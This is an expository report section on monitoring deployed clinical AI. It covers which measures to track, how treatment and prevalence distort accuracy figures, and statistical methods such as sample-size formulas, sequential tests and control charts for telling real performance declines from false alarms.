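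Research gives little help in choosing what to track. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 sources that described specific monitoring methods. Of these, 27 covered accuracy measures such as sensitivity and predictive values, 11 how well a model ranks patients, 6 calibration, 4 downstream or substitute outcomes, and 3 results by patient group. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using their methods in clinical care.

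Few sources gave any reason for the measures they chose, and Andersen and colleagues attribute this to tradition. Each method designed specially for clinical AI appeared in only one source, so nobody had confirmed it elsewhere, and Andersen and colleagues call for research that compares methods across clinical settings. Their review's searches ended in November 2023, and almost all the measures it lists are for predictions and images, not generated text. For now, the case for each measure rests mainly on reasoning about what it can detect, with some support from individual studies.

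### Inputs and outputs

The simplest input check is whether the model receives the cases it should. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* describes a large hospital that used AI to look for unexpected lung clots on routine CT scans. The software failed to analyse 21.3% of those scans. It caught 65.6% of the clots on scans it analysed, but only 60.0% of the clots on all eligible scans. A hospital that scored only the software's results would not count the clots on scans the software skipped. Hospitals can calculate the share of skipped scans every day from the image archive and the software's log.

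A hospital can also compare a model's inputs with past inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, did this for a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 its monitor detected a shift in the results of one blood test. Detecting the shift did not show whether it mattered, so the team reran the model with and without a correction for it. They concluded that a similar change in a more important input could have affected the predictions.

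Input checks need no labels, but they miss drift that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as the effect of a new treatment. Checking each input separately can also miss a change in the relationship between inputs, such as age and obesity.

Monitoring should also track the model's output, such as the number of flags per day or the average predicted risk. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of an expert group that MHRA convened. It describes a breast-screening model that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography machine, although nobody had changed the model. A daily count of recalls would have revealed this increase quickly and without labels.

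*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that a change in outputs does not by itself show that performance has worsened. Epic's sepsis alerts, for example, rose early in the pandemic partly because the patients still in hospital were sicker. Performance can also worsen while the total number of flags stays the same, if the model misses more cases and raises more false alarms.

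### Accuracy against labels

Sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) measure the model's errors directly. Both need labels, and the wait for labels varies. A radiologist's report may arrive within the hour, the outcome of a 30-day risk prediction takes 30 days, and a cancer that screening missed may go undetected for years. One source in the review by Andersen and colleagues suggests using deaths within 5 days as an early substitute when a model predicts deaths within 30. That would speed up monitoring, but it would miss a fault that affects only predictions of later deaths.

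Labels can also be wrong. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency head scans, on which the researchers confirmed 176 bleeds. The AI tools flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, including 8 that a second radiologist also missed. If a hospital had used the first radiologist's readings as labels, it would have counted all 24 correct flags as false alarms.

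*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546 of them (84%). An experienced radiologist reviewed the discrepancies and agreed with the original report in all but two scans. Even a difference in the size or location of a harmless nodule counted as a discrepancy, but 340 of the scans had discrepancies that could have affected a patient's care. Disagreement between a model and a report is therefore a good way to find cases for review, but someone still has to decide which was wrong.

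Labels may disappear if software replaces radiologists in reading scans. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that a hospital can't audit discrepancies when no radiologist has written a report. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal.

### When predictive value falls but the model has not changed

Suppose a hospital runs a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 scans a year. The condition is present in 5% of scans in the first year and 2% in the second. The first two columns of figures show the results. The last column shows a different second year, in which the condition is still present in 5% of scans but the model has become much worse at finding it.

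| | First year | Condition becomes rarer | Model gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with the condition | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 42% |
| Correct flags | 450 | 180 | 210 |
| False flags | 950 | 980 | 950 |
| All flags | 1,400 | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 16% | 18% |
| Missed cases | 50 | 20 | 290 |

Positive predictive value can halve when a condition becomes rarer, even if the model is exactly as good as before. This happened when the brain-bleed model moved from the test set to the hospital. A fall in positive predictive value therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has got worse.

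They also shouldn't conclude that all is well. In the last column the model misses 290 patients, yet the hospital sees the same number of flags and almost the same predictive value as in the harmless case. Checking flagged scans would barely help distinguish this from the harmless case. The hospital could tell them apart by checking a random 500 unflagged scans, which would contain about one missed case if the condition had become rarer and about 16 if the model had got worse.

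If sensitivity and specificity have not fallen, the hospital next needs to find out why the condition is rarer. Doctors may be scanning more low-risk patients, or real cases may be missing from the records. The hospital must also decide whether the model is still worth using, since staff now deal with more than five false flags for each correct one, up from two. The hospital could raise the threshold for a flag or use the model only for higher-risk patients.

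One source in the scoping review recommends dividing predictive value by prevalence to correct for such changes. In this example, that overcorrects. The ratio rises from 6.4 to 7.8, so the unchanged model would seem to have improved.

### Calibration and patient groups

For models that give a probability, monitoring should track calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes) as well as accuracy at one threshold. The simplest check of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio. If a model's predicted risks add up to 100 deaths and 80 patients die, the ratio is 0.8 and the model overestimates risk on average. A ratio of 1 can still hide errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the rest. The calibration slope can reveal that pattern. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, recommend following a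 few measures of ranking, calibration and results at the working threshold, because harm may not show up in a single summary figure.

Calibration checks need the predicted probability and the outcome for every patient, or for a representative sample, so they can't be done until the prediction period ends. They can also be misleading when treatment prevents the predicted outcome.

Any of these measures can look stable overall while the model gets worse for one group of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have a condition, 100 of them from a minority group, and a model finds 90% of cases in every group. If its sensitivity in the minority group falls to 60%, overall sensitivity falls only to 87%. A hospital can find the problem by measuring sensitivity separately for each group, but only if it reliably records which group each patient belongs to.

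Monitoring should split results by technical factors, such as scan timing, as well as by demographic ones. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues found no significant difference in discrepancies by sex or age. The lung-clot software found 78% of clots on scans taken in an earlier phase of the injected dye's passage through the body and 56% on scans taken in a later one. These percentages come from only about 30 clots, so the difference may be due to chance. Small numbers are the usual problem when results are split into groups. Of the three sources on fairness that Andersen and colleagues found, only one reported using its method in practice.

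### What clinicians do with the output

Monitoring should track how staff respond to a model, because an accurate model can fail if they ignore it and a faulty one can do more harm if they trust it. Electronic records log most of the relevant actions, so the data are easy to collect and available the same day. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians reject. There is only poor evidence that a high override rate means the model is often wrong.

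*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a simple rule-based alert about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode the alert 4% of the time, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode the same alert 52% of the time. In 845 of the 882 overrides, the patient had taken such a drug before, which clinicians may have seen as a good reason to continue.

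Clinicians may also override an alert because they want more information before acting on it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 blood-pressure alerts. In 650 of those cases, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

Clinicians who override the model are sometimes wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors used an AI tool that got the main diagnosis right on 95 of 100 ear images. Doctors who first disagreed with the tool and then rejected its answer were right in only 33 of 104 cases. The test used only images on which two specialists agreed, so doctors in a clinic, with harder cases and more information, might have better reasons to disagree.

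Ignored alerts are more informative when there is a comparison. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but did not have to change their decision. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red rating and also ran the tool silently for a second group of clinicians, who could not see the alerts.

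At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. No measure of the model's accuracy would have revealed this problem. Penda then made the tool faster and coached its staff, and the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts while staying at 40% in the silent group.

Unresolved red ratings pointed to poorer care, except those for the choice of tests. Independent doctors found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red rating for diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended green. They still found no diagnostic error in more than half of the red visits.

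A low override rate may be more worrying than a high one, because it can mean that clinicians are accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. The override rate in that experiment would have looked reassuringly low despite these errors.

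To detect unexamined acceptance, a monitor needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the output, and what the right answer was. It can then calculate two rates:

- how often clinicians who were wrong adopt correct advice
- how often clinicians who were right resist incorrect advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates while 46 physicians answered skin-disease questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. Each rate was about 64%, and the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

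Hospitals rarely have this information, because clinicians usually see the output before they record an opinion. Hospitals could collect it by asking clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the output in a sample of cases, or by testing staff on old cases with known AI errors. For everyday use, *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* suggests splitting override rates by specialty, ward, seniority and role. An overall average would hide the difference if senior doctors rejected most alerts and junior doctors accepted most.

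### Patient outcomes

Outcomes such as deaths, readmissions and delays in treatment can reveal harm that the other measures miss, for instance when false alarms take nurses away from other patients. But many things besides the model affect outcomes, so a hospital cannot tell from a rise in deaths alone what caused it. Some outcomes also take months to appear, and patients may be readmitted or die at another hospital.

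In the Nairobi study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, but it remained unclear whether their patients did better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

Researchers often settle for something easier to measure than harm to patients. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* reviewed 32 studies of software that warns about medicines. Five used harm to patients as their main outcome, and only one found a significant effect on harm. Most of the significant effects were on what clinicians did, such as what they prescribed. Such intermediate measures are reasonable for routine monitoring when good evidence links them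 to patient outcomes. For example, a hospital could track the time from scan to treatment for stroke patients, because faster treatment is known to help.

### Text with no single right answer

Two good discharge summaries of the same hospital stay can have almost no sentences in common, so a generated summary cannot be scored by checking it against a single correct answer. Clinicians can judge the text instead, but they often disagree. In the Nairobi study, two doctors independently rated 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Separate counts of specific failures should be easier to agree on than one overall rating.

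Invented findings are the easiest to count because a reviewer can check each statement in the text against the patient's record. In *What's Going On With Me*, an early study that used GPT-4 to rewrite discharge letters for patients, reviewers checked 860 sentences and found 31 that were medically incorrect and 207 with information that was not in the original letter. Most of these additions were not errors, so a monitor should count unsupported claims about the patient separately from general medical explanation. It should also grade severity, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong appointment time.

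That method misses omissions. A note that leaves out a penicillin allergy can score 100% if every sentence in it is true. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from consultations, explains that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. A reviewer should therefore start from the record or the recording, list the facts the text must contain, and count how many are missing.

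Advice can be accurate but unsafe, for example if a chatbot correctly describes the causes of chest pain but doesn't tell a patient with warning signs to call an ambulance. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework from Google (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), therefore scores accuracy, safety and usefulness separately. To score safety, reviewers consider what the user might do after reading the text, how bad the result could be and how likely it is.

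Monitoring should test whether the tool answers the same case consistently, which a review of one output per patient cannot show. The hospital or vendor can submit a case ten times and count the answers that would lead to different care. Differences in wording do not matter, but if nine answers send a patient to hospital and one advises waiting a week, the tool is unreliable for that case. Repeating the same cases each month would also show whether the vendor had changed the underlying model.

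All these reviews take clinicians' time, but tracking what users do with the drafts can't replace them. Staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients, according to logs reported in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Low use is a fair sign that a tool isn't helping much, but high use with few edits doesn't show that the drafts are correct. In a simulation described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, Epocrates reports.

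Comparing drafts with doctors' own replies has a similar weakness, because a draft with one wrong dose can closely resemble a good reply and a safe draft may differ from it throughout. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that Dartmouth researchers made this comparison across 146,000 patient conversations and found that drafts often skipped follow-up questions. Another model can score drafts in bulk, but its scoring rules may miss a type of harm, so clinicians still need to review fresh samples, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues.

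### Legal thresholds and prompts for investigation

A measure can support a penalty or a suspension only if the manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator would all get the same figure from the same cases. The measure should also get worse mainly when the product gets worse, and be hard to improve without helping patients. Few of the measures meet all three conditions.

| Measure | When the data arrive | Best legal use |
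|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible cases processed | Same day | Threshold |
| Changes in inputs or outputs | Same day | Prompt for investigation |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Hours to years | Threshold, if the rules define the label and require checks of unflagged cases |
| Positive predictive value | Hours to years | Prompt for investigation, because prevalence affects it |
| Calibration | After the prediction period | Usually a prompt, because treatment can change the outcome |
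| Results by patient group | As for the measure being split | Threshold for large groups, prompt for small ones |
| Overrides and ignored alerts | Same day | Prompt for investigation |
| Serious errors in generated text | Days, after clinicians' review | Threshold, if reviewers can agree on what counts |
| Patient outcomes | Days to years | Prompt, unless there is a sound comparison group |

Override rates would make a particularly bad threshold. If a hospital were fined whenever staff rejected more than 30% of recommendations, managers could comply by pressing staff to accept them, including the wrong ones. Penda showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. This seems to have helped because the alerts were generally good, but the same pressure would be dangerous with a worse model.

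A measure can trigger a legal duty to look for a fault even if it cannot prove one. Ardic and Dinc recommend tying each indicator to an action chosen in advance. A rule could require the manufacturer and the hospital to check a sample of cases within a week if a screening model's recall rate doubled, without presuming that anyone was to blame. In the mammography case, that check would have led them to the scanner update. Whether the model had to be suspended would then depend only on the accuracy figures from the sample.

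## How to tell a real decline from a false alarm

A rule that suspends a model when its sensitivity falls below 90% has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital finds 40 brain bleeds a month and its model catches 92% of them on average. In about one month in five, the model will miss at least five bleeds and score below 90%. A regulator that acted on monthly figures would therefore have about a 94% chance of suspending this good model within a year. The rule can also miss a real decline, because a model whose true sensitivity has dropped to 85% will still score 90% or better in about one month in four.

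A manufacturer can fairly contest a penalty based on one bad month. To make a threshold enforceable, the manufacturer, hospital and regulator need to agree beforehand on how many cases to check, how to choose them and how far below 90% the result must fall before anyone acts.

### What a valid test promises

A statistical test usually assumes that the model still meets the standard, then measures how surprising the results would be if that were true. A false alarm occurs when the test signals a decline that has not happened, and a missed decline occurs when it fails to signal a real one. Power is the chance of detecting a decline of a given size. For a fixed number of cases, a stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more declines. By convention, many researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, but missing one real decline in five may be unacceptable when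 the condition is a brain bleed.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that all monitoring of clinical prediction models should have stated error rates like these. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

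One proposal is to test for changes in the data separately from changes in performance, because a change in the data may do no harm. It includes two performance tests. The first checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated margin since before release, and the second checks whether it has fallen below a fixed floor. The results can differ. If a model caught 95% of brain bleeds before release and now catches 91%, it has fallen by more than a three-point margin but still meets a 90% floor. Clinicians have to choose the margin or floor, since statistics cannot determine how many missed bleeds are acceptable.

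Dolin and colleagues prefer such tests to models that keep retraining themselves on new data. Those models need frequent labels, can adapt to random fluctuations and leave auditors with no fixed version to examine. One limitation of the tests is that they treat the cases within each period as independent. The paper also does not cover generative AI.

A more serious problem for enforcement is that a model passes unless the data show a decline. If a company checks only 20 bleeds against a 90% floor, a model with a true sensitivity of 85% will pass about five times in six. Companies would then have a reason to check as few cases as possible. Because Dolin and colleagues' margin test presumes no decline, it cannot demonstrate sustained performance, although they suggest it is useful for that purpose.

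A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by requiring the company to show that sensitivity is above 85%. A company whose model truly catches 90% of bleeds would then need about 280 confirmed bleeds to have an 80% chance of passing, and would usually fail if it checked only 20. This rule is fairer to patients but harder on small companies and on those that make products for rare conditions.

### How many cases a test needs

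To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the usual approximation is:

n = [1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 252

The figure 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate for a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline, and 0.842 sets the power. The square roots reflect how much results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the decline, detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

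Only patients with the condition count towards the 252. If 1% of scans show it, the hospital needs about 25,200 scans. The table shows the wait for a hospital that does 1,000 relevant scans a month.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Scans at 1% prevalence | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 6,900 | 7 months |
| 85% | 252 | 25,200 | 25 months |
| 88% | about 1,470 | about 147,000 | 12 years |

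During the 25 months needed to collect enough data for the test, a model at 85% would miss about 38 patients instead of 25. Even with that data, the test would miss one real decline in five.

Comparing two periods takes more cases than comparing one period with a fixed minimum, because chance affects the earlier figure as well. Detecting the same five-point fall then takes about 540 confirmed cases in each period.

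The hospital in the brain-bleed example is in a better position because it finds 500 bleeds a year, so it would have 252 in six months. Its model went from catching 95% of bleeds to catching 85%, and detecting a drop of that size from a known 95% takes only about 43 bleeds, or roughly one month. Its full-year result of 425 bleeds caught out of 500 would also be strong evidence that the model is below a 90% floor. A model that truly met the floor would do that badly less than once in a thousand years.

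Dolin and colleagues suggest that hospitals can reduce labelling by choosing the most informative cases to label, or by using substitute labels such as billing codes or earlier outcomes. For instance, scans scored just below the model's threshold probably contain more missed bleeds than scans scored near zero, so a hospital could label more of them. It would still need to label some scans from every score range and weight the results to match the full set, or the hard cases would make the model look worse than it is. Substitute labels can change in quality, so a change in billing practice could look like a change in the model.

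### What pooling gains and assumes

If 25 such hospitals pool their results in a registry, they collect 250 confirmed cases a month and can run the test after about one month instead of 25. This assumes they use the same version of the model, define the condition the same way and have all suffered the same decline.

Suppose instead that only five of the 25 hospitals have a new scanner, and sensitivity falls to 85% only there. The pooled figure drops from 90% to 89%, and detecting a one-point fall takes about 5,700 cases, or 23 months, so pooling saves almost no time. If the registry analyses those five hospitals as a separate group, they produce 50 cases a month and reach the 252 needed to detect the five-point fall in about five months.

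Patients at one hospital also share staff, equipment and referral patterns, so 252 pooled cases may carry less information than 252 unrelated ones. The registry should allow for this when it sets the sample size.

People may not know in advance that the scanner affects the results, so a registry would have to sort the results by scanner, software version, patient group and many other factors. Each split adds another test that could give a false alarm.

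### The cost of repeated testing

A hospital that tests five measures on each of 50 models every month runs 3,000 tests a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, those tests will produce about 150 alarms a year, or about three a week, even if no model has declined. If the tests are related, the average is still 150, but the alarms tend to arrive in clusters.

Real declines are easy to miss among the false alarms. If 30 of the 3,000 tests are on models that have declined, 80% power gives 24 correct alarms and about 149 false ones. Staff who find about six false alarms for every real decline may stop investigating.

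The hospital could make every test strict enough that the chance of any false alarm during the year is 5%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would then take about 950 cases instead of 252. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, which usually leaves the tests with more power to detect a real decline.

A simpler option is to repeat any failed test on fresh cases before acting. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.25%, so the 150 false alarms fall to seven or eight. However, the chance of catching a real decline also falls, from 80% to 64%, and the second sample takes time to collect. Repeating the test makes more sense before suspending a model than before calling the manufacturer.

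### Sequential tests and control charts

Waiting for all 252 cases is wasteful if the model's performance has plainly collapsed after 60. But if staff run an ordinary test after every few cases and stop at the first bad result, the chance of a false alarm rises far above 5%. Sequential tests avoid this problem. According to *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), they must keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm within a fixed limit, however long the monitoring runs.

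One such test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each missed bleed multiplies the score by 1.5, because a miss is 1.5 times as likely at 85% sensitivity as at 90% (15% versus 10%). Each caught bleed multiplies it by 0.944, which is 85 divided by 90. If sensitivity is still 90%, gains and losses balance on average, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check the score after every case and raise the alarm at 20 without pushing the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

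If sensitivity is 85% from the start, the score takes roughly 250 bleeds on average to reach 20, about the same as the fixed test. At 75%, it takes a little over 50. The score is slower to detect a decline if the model has worked well for a long time first. After a year at 90%, the score will typically have shrunk below 0.01, and a fall to 85% could then take more than a year to detect.

Control charts, which factories developed to monitor production lines, are better at detecting late declines. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, could add 7 points for each missed bleed and subtract 1 for each caught bleed. At 90% sensitivity the total tends to drift down, and at 85% it drifts up by about a fifth of a point per bleed. The total is never allowed to fall below zero, so past success doesn't delay the alarm much. Any such chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so the hospital has to set the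 alarm level high enough to make false alarms acceptably rare.

A simpler control chart, the Shewhart chart, flags any result more than three standard deviations from the usual level. With 40 bleeds a month and a usual sensitivity of 90%, the lower limit is about 76%, so the chart would catch a sudden collapse but usually miss a fall to 85%. Another kind of chart, suited to gradual declines, averages past results with more weight on recent ones.

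The most direct comparison of these methods comes from outside medicine. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested them on software in which one language model grades another's answers. In two datasets, a rolling test common in industry raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams without drift, while a sequential test did so on about 3%. The sequential test still detected 97% of the drifts in one dataset and 83% to 100% in the other.

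These guarantees hold only if the data behave as the test assumes. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), one type of sequential detector, run on real forecasting data, raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The automatic response to alarms also did more harm than the alarms themselves. The paper recommends that anyone relying on such a guarantee also publish how many alarms the system raises on clean data. Clinical data are likely to break the assumptions too. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that factories have much more uniform data than hospitals and much finer control over data collection.

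A sensible contract would therefore make the response to a first alarm cheap and easy to reverse, such as labelling another 200 scans. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) finds the sequential methods promising but says nobody had yet applied them to judging whether evidence is good enough for governance. A company facing a penalty could reasonably ask how the chosen test had performed on hospital data.

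### When treatment makes a good model look bad

Collecting more data cannot correct an outcome label that treatment has changed. Suppose a model predicts which of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 100 would deteriorate, and the model flags 80 of these and 120 other patients. Staff treat everyone flagged and prevent 40 of the 80 from deteriorating.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
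|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who stay well | 120 | 160 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 780 | 780 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model has not changed and 40 patients are better off, but its measured positive predictive value has halved and its measured sensitivity has fallen by 13 points. If the treatment worked every time, measured sensitivity would be zero. Conversely, if staff grew tired of the alerts and stopped responding, both figures would recover while patients got worse care.

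Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with records from a real deterioration model. They randomly marked some flagged patients as treated, and then some of those as saved. As they made treatment more frequent and more effective, the model's apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions never changed. An AUROC of 0.24 is much worse than guessing, because the patients with the highest scores had become the least likely to deteriorate. A hospital that trusted this figure might retrain or abandon a model that was helping patients.

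This distortion mainly affects predictions of events that treatment can prevent. Treating a brain bleed does not change what the scan showed, so a legal minimum for sensitivity is much easier to defend for image reading than for predictions of deterioration or sepsis.

### Withheld alerts and causal adjustment

The most reliable remedy is to withhold alerts from some randomly chosen patients and score the model on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists such hold-out groups among the ways to get unbiased data from a model in use. In the deterioration example, however, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, with the usual error rates, would take about 420 patients who deteriorate without treatment prompted by an alert. The model would have flagged more than 300 of them, and treatment would have prevented deterioration in half of those, so more than 150 patients would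 deteriorate because their alerts were withheld.

Ansari and colleagues raise this objection for models that have become part of standard care, where patients without an alert may also get less than their fair share of attention. Withholding alerts is easier to justify when a hospital first installs a model and nobody knows whether the alerts help. MetroHealth was in roughly that position when it ran its randomised comparison of sepsis warnings. The better the alerts work, the harder it is to justify withholding them from a comparison group. The hospital could limit the harm by withholding alerts only for patients just above the threshold, but it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

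A simple way to avoid withholding alerts is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues describe this option in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. But the flagged patients whom doctors leave untreated are often those they judge to be in little danger, so the model's alerts would look less accurate than they are.

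Researchers can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) points out that the correction fails when a hospital treats everyone above a fixed score, because there are no untreated high-risk patients. Pausing the treatment for everyone would give data unaffected by it, but the hospital would have to send its treatment team home or find them other work.

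If a randomised trial of the treatment exists, its control group gives an unbiased test of the model. Chen and colleagues also use the treated group, by estimating how likely each treated patient was to have the outcome without treatment. Their method still requires a trial, but in their experiments it identified the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate how many bad outcomes the model prevented, and then add them back. In the deterioration example, 6% of all patients deteriorated instead of 10%, so the model's effect was a reduction of four percentage points. Alerts went to 20% of patients. The corrected figures are:

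- positive predictive value = 20% + (4% ÷ 20%) = 40%
- sensitivity = 1 − (2% ÷ 10%) = 80%, where 2% is the share of all patients who deteriorated without an alert and 10% is the share who would have deteriorated without the model

Both match the true values. But nobody observes the 10%, so the hospital has to estimate it from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff now use it. In this example, staff gave 200 more patients the treatment, which lowered their risk by 20 percentage points on average. If the hospital wrongly put the reduction at 10 points, the corrected positive predictive value would be 30% and the corrected sensitivity 75%, and an unchanged model would still seem to have declined. If it put the reduction at 30 points, the corrected sensitivity would be 83%, which could hide a real decline. A manufacturer making this estimate for its own product would have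 an incentive to overestimate the reduction.

Estimating the treatment's effect from ordinary records is hard because doctors treat the sickest patients first, and those patients do worse anyway. The method works only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no one can test this. Their corrected figures closely tracked the true ones in simulations with a million patients, but in every scenario they assumed that clinicians gave no weight to information the model lacked. Real doctors often notice things the record leaves out, such as how ill a patient looks.

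The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit Epic's repeatedly updated sepsis score. For now, causal adjustment is useful for checking whether treatment could explain an apparent decline, but it depends too much on one uncertain estimate to justify a penalty.

Ansari and colleagues also show that a hospital can monitor the share of unflagged patients who deteriorate (20 out of 800 in the example) without correcting it, if the model affects care only through its alerts. Treatment prompted by an alert does not change what happens to unflagged patients, so successful treatment could not cause this share to rise. A rise would not prove that the model had got worse, though, because patients may be sicker.

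### Looking for drift without labels

Labels are slow and expensive to obtain, so researchers have tried to detect declines from a model's inputs and outputs alone. One method trains a second model to tell recent images from older ones, which it can do only if the images have changed.

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested how well changes in input images predict lost accuracy. Using a model that looks for tumours in tissue images, they compared three hospitals that shared one type of scanner with two hospitals that each used a different type. Every measure showed a very large change at both of the other hospitals, about 25 times normal variation on two of the measures. The area under the curve (AUC, the same measure as AUROC) fell by about 0.25 at one of them but rose slightly at the other, even though one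 measure put the second hospital's images about twice as far from the originals as the first's.

A similar mismatch appeared over time in a single health system. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in Mississauga, Canada, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their drift detector detected the arrival of COVID-19, but the average AUROC of a model that identifies 14 conditions barely changed. The average may have hidden changes in performance on individual conditions, which proved more sensitive to drift in later experiments.

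Drift detectors need large samples too. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, 500 images were never enough to detect the change. With 4,000 images, the detector flagged the change only once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic might take months to collect that many images.

Some studies have found a closer link between drift and performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, followed a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector picked up changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease at the same time. The detector found no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive version of another blood test. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization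 of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, linked a large shift in one Boston hospital's records to worse predictions of death. That shift was mainly a switch to a new diagnosis coding system, which the hospital would have known about without a detector.

Performance can also fall without any useful warning. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's positive predictive value dropped from 78% to below 70% while no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. These monitors checked 22 inputs at every step, so some raised occasional alarms by chance even before the drift began. A monitor with immediate labels detected the decline soon after it started, but it never raised an alarm during the simulation when labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

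The model's own confidence may be a better guide than its inputs. Guan and Zhou measured confidence by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from 50%. Confidence fell at the hospital where accuracy collapsed and rose at the hospital where accuracy held up. They repeated the comparison on 20 batches of images from each hospital and got the same result, but this is still evidence from only two hospitals.

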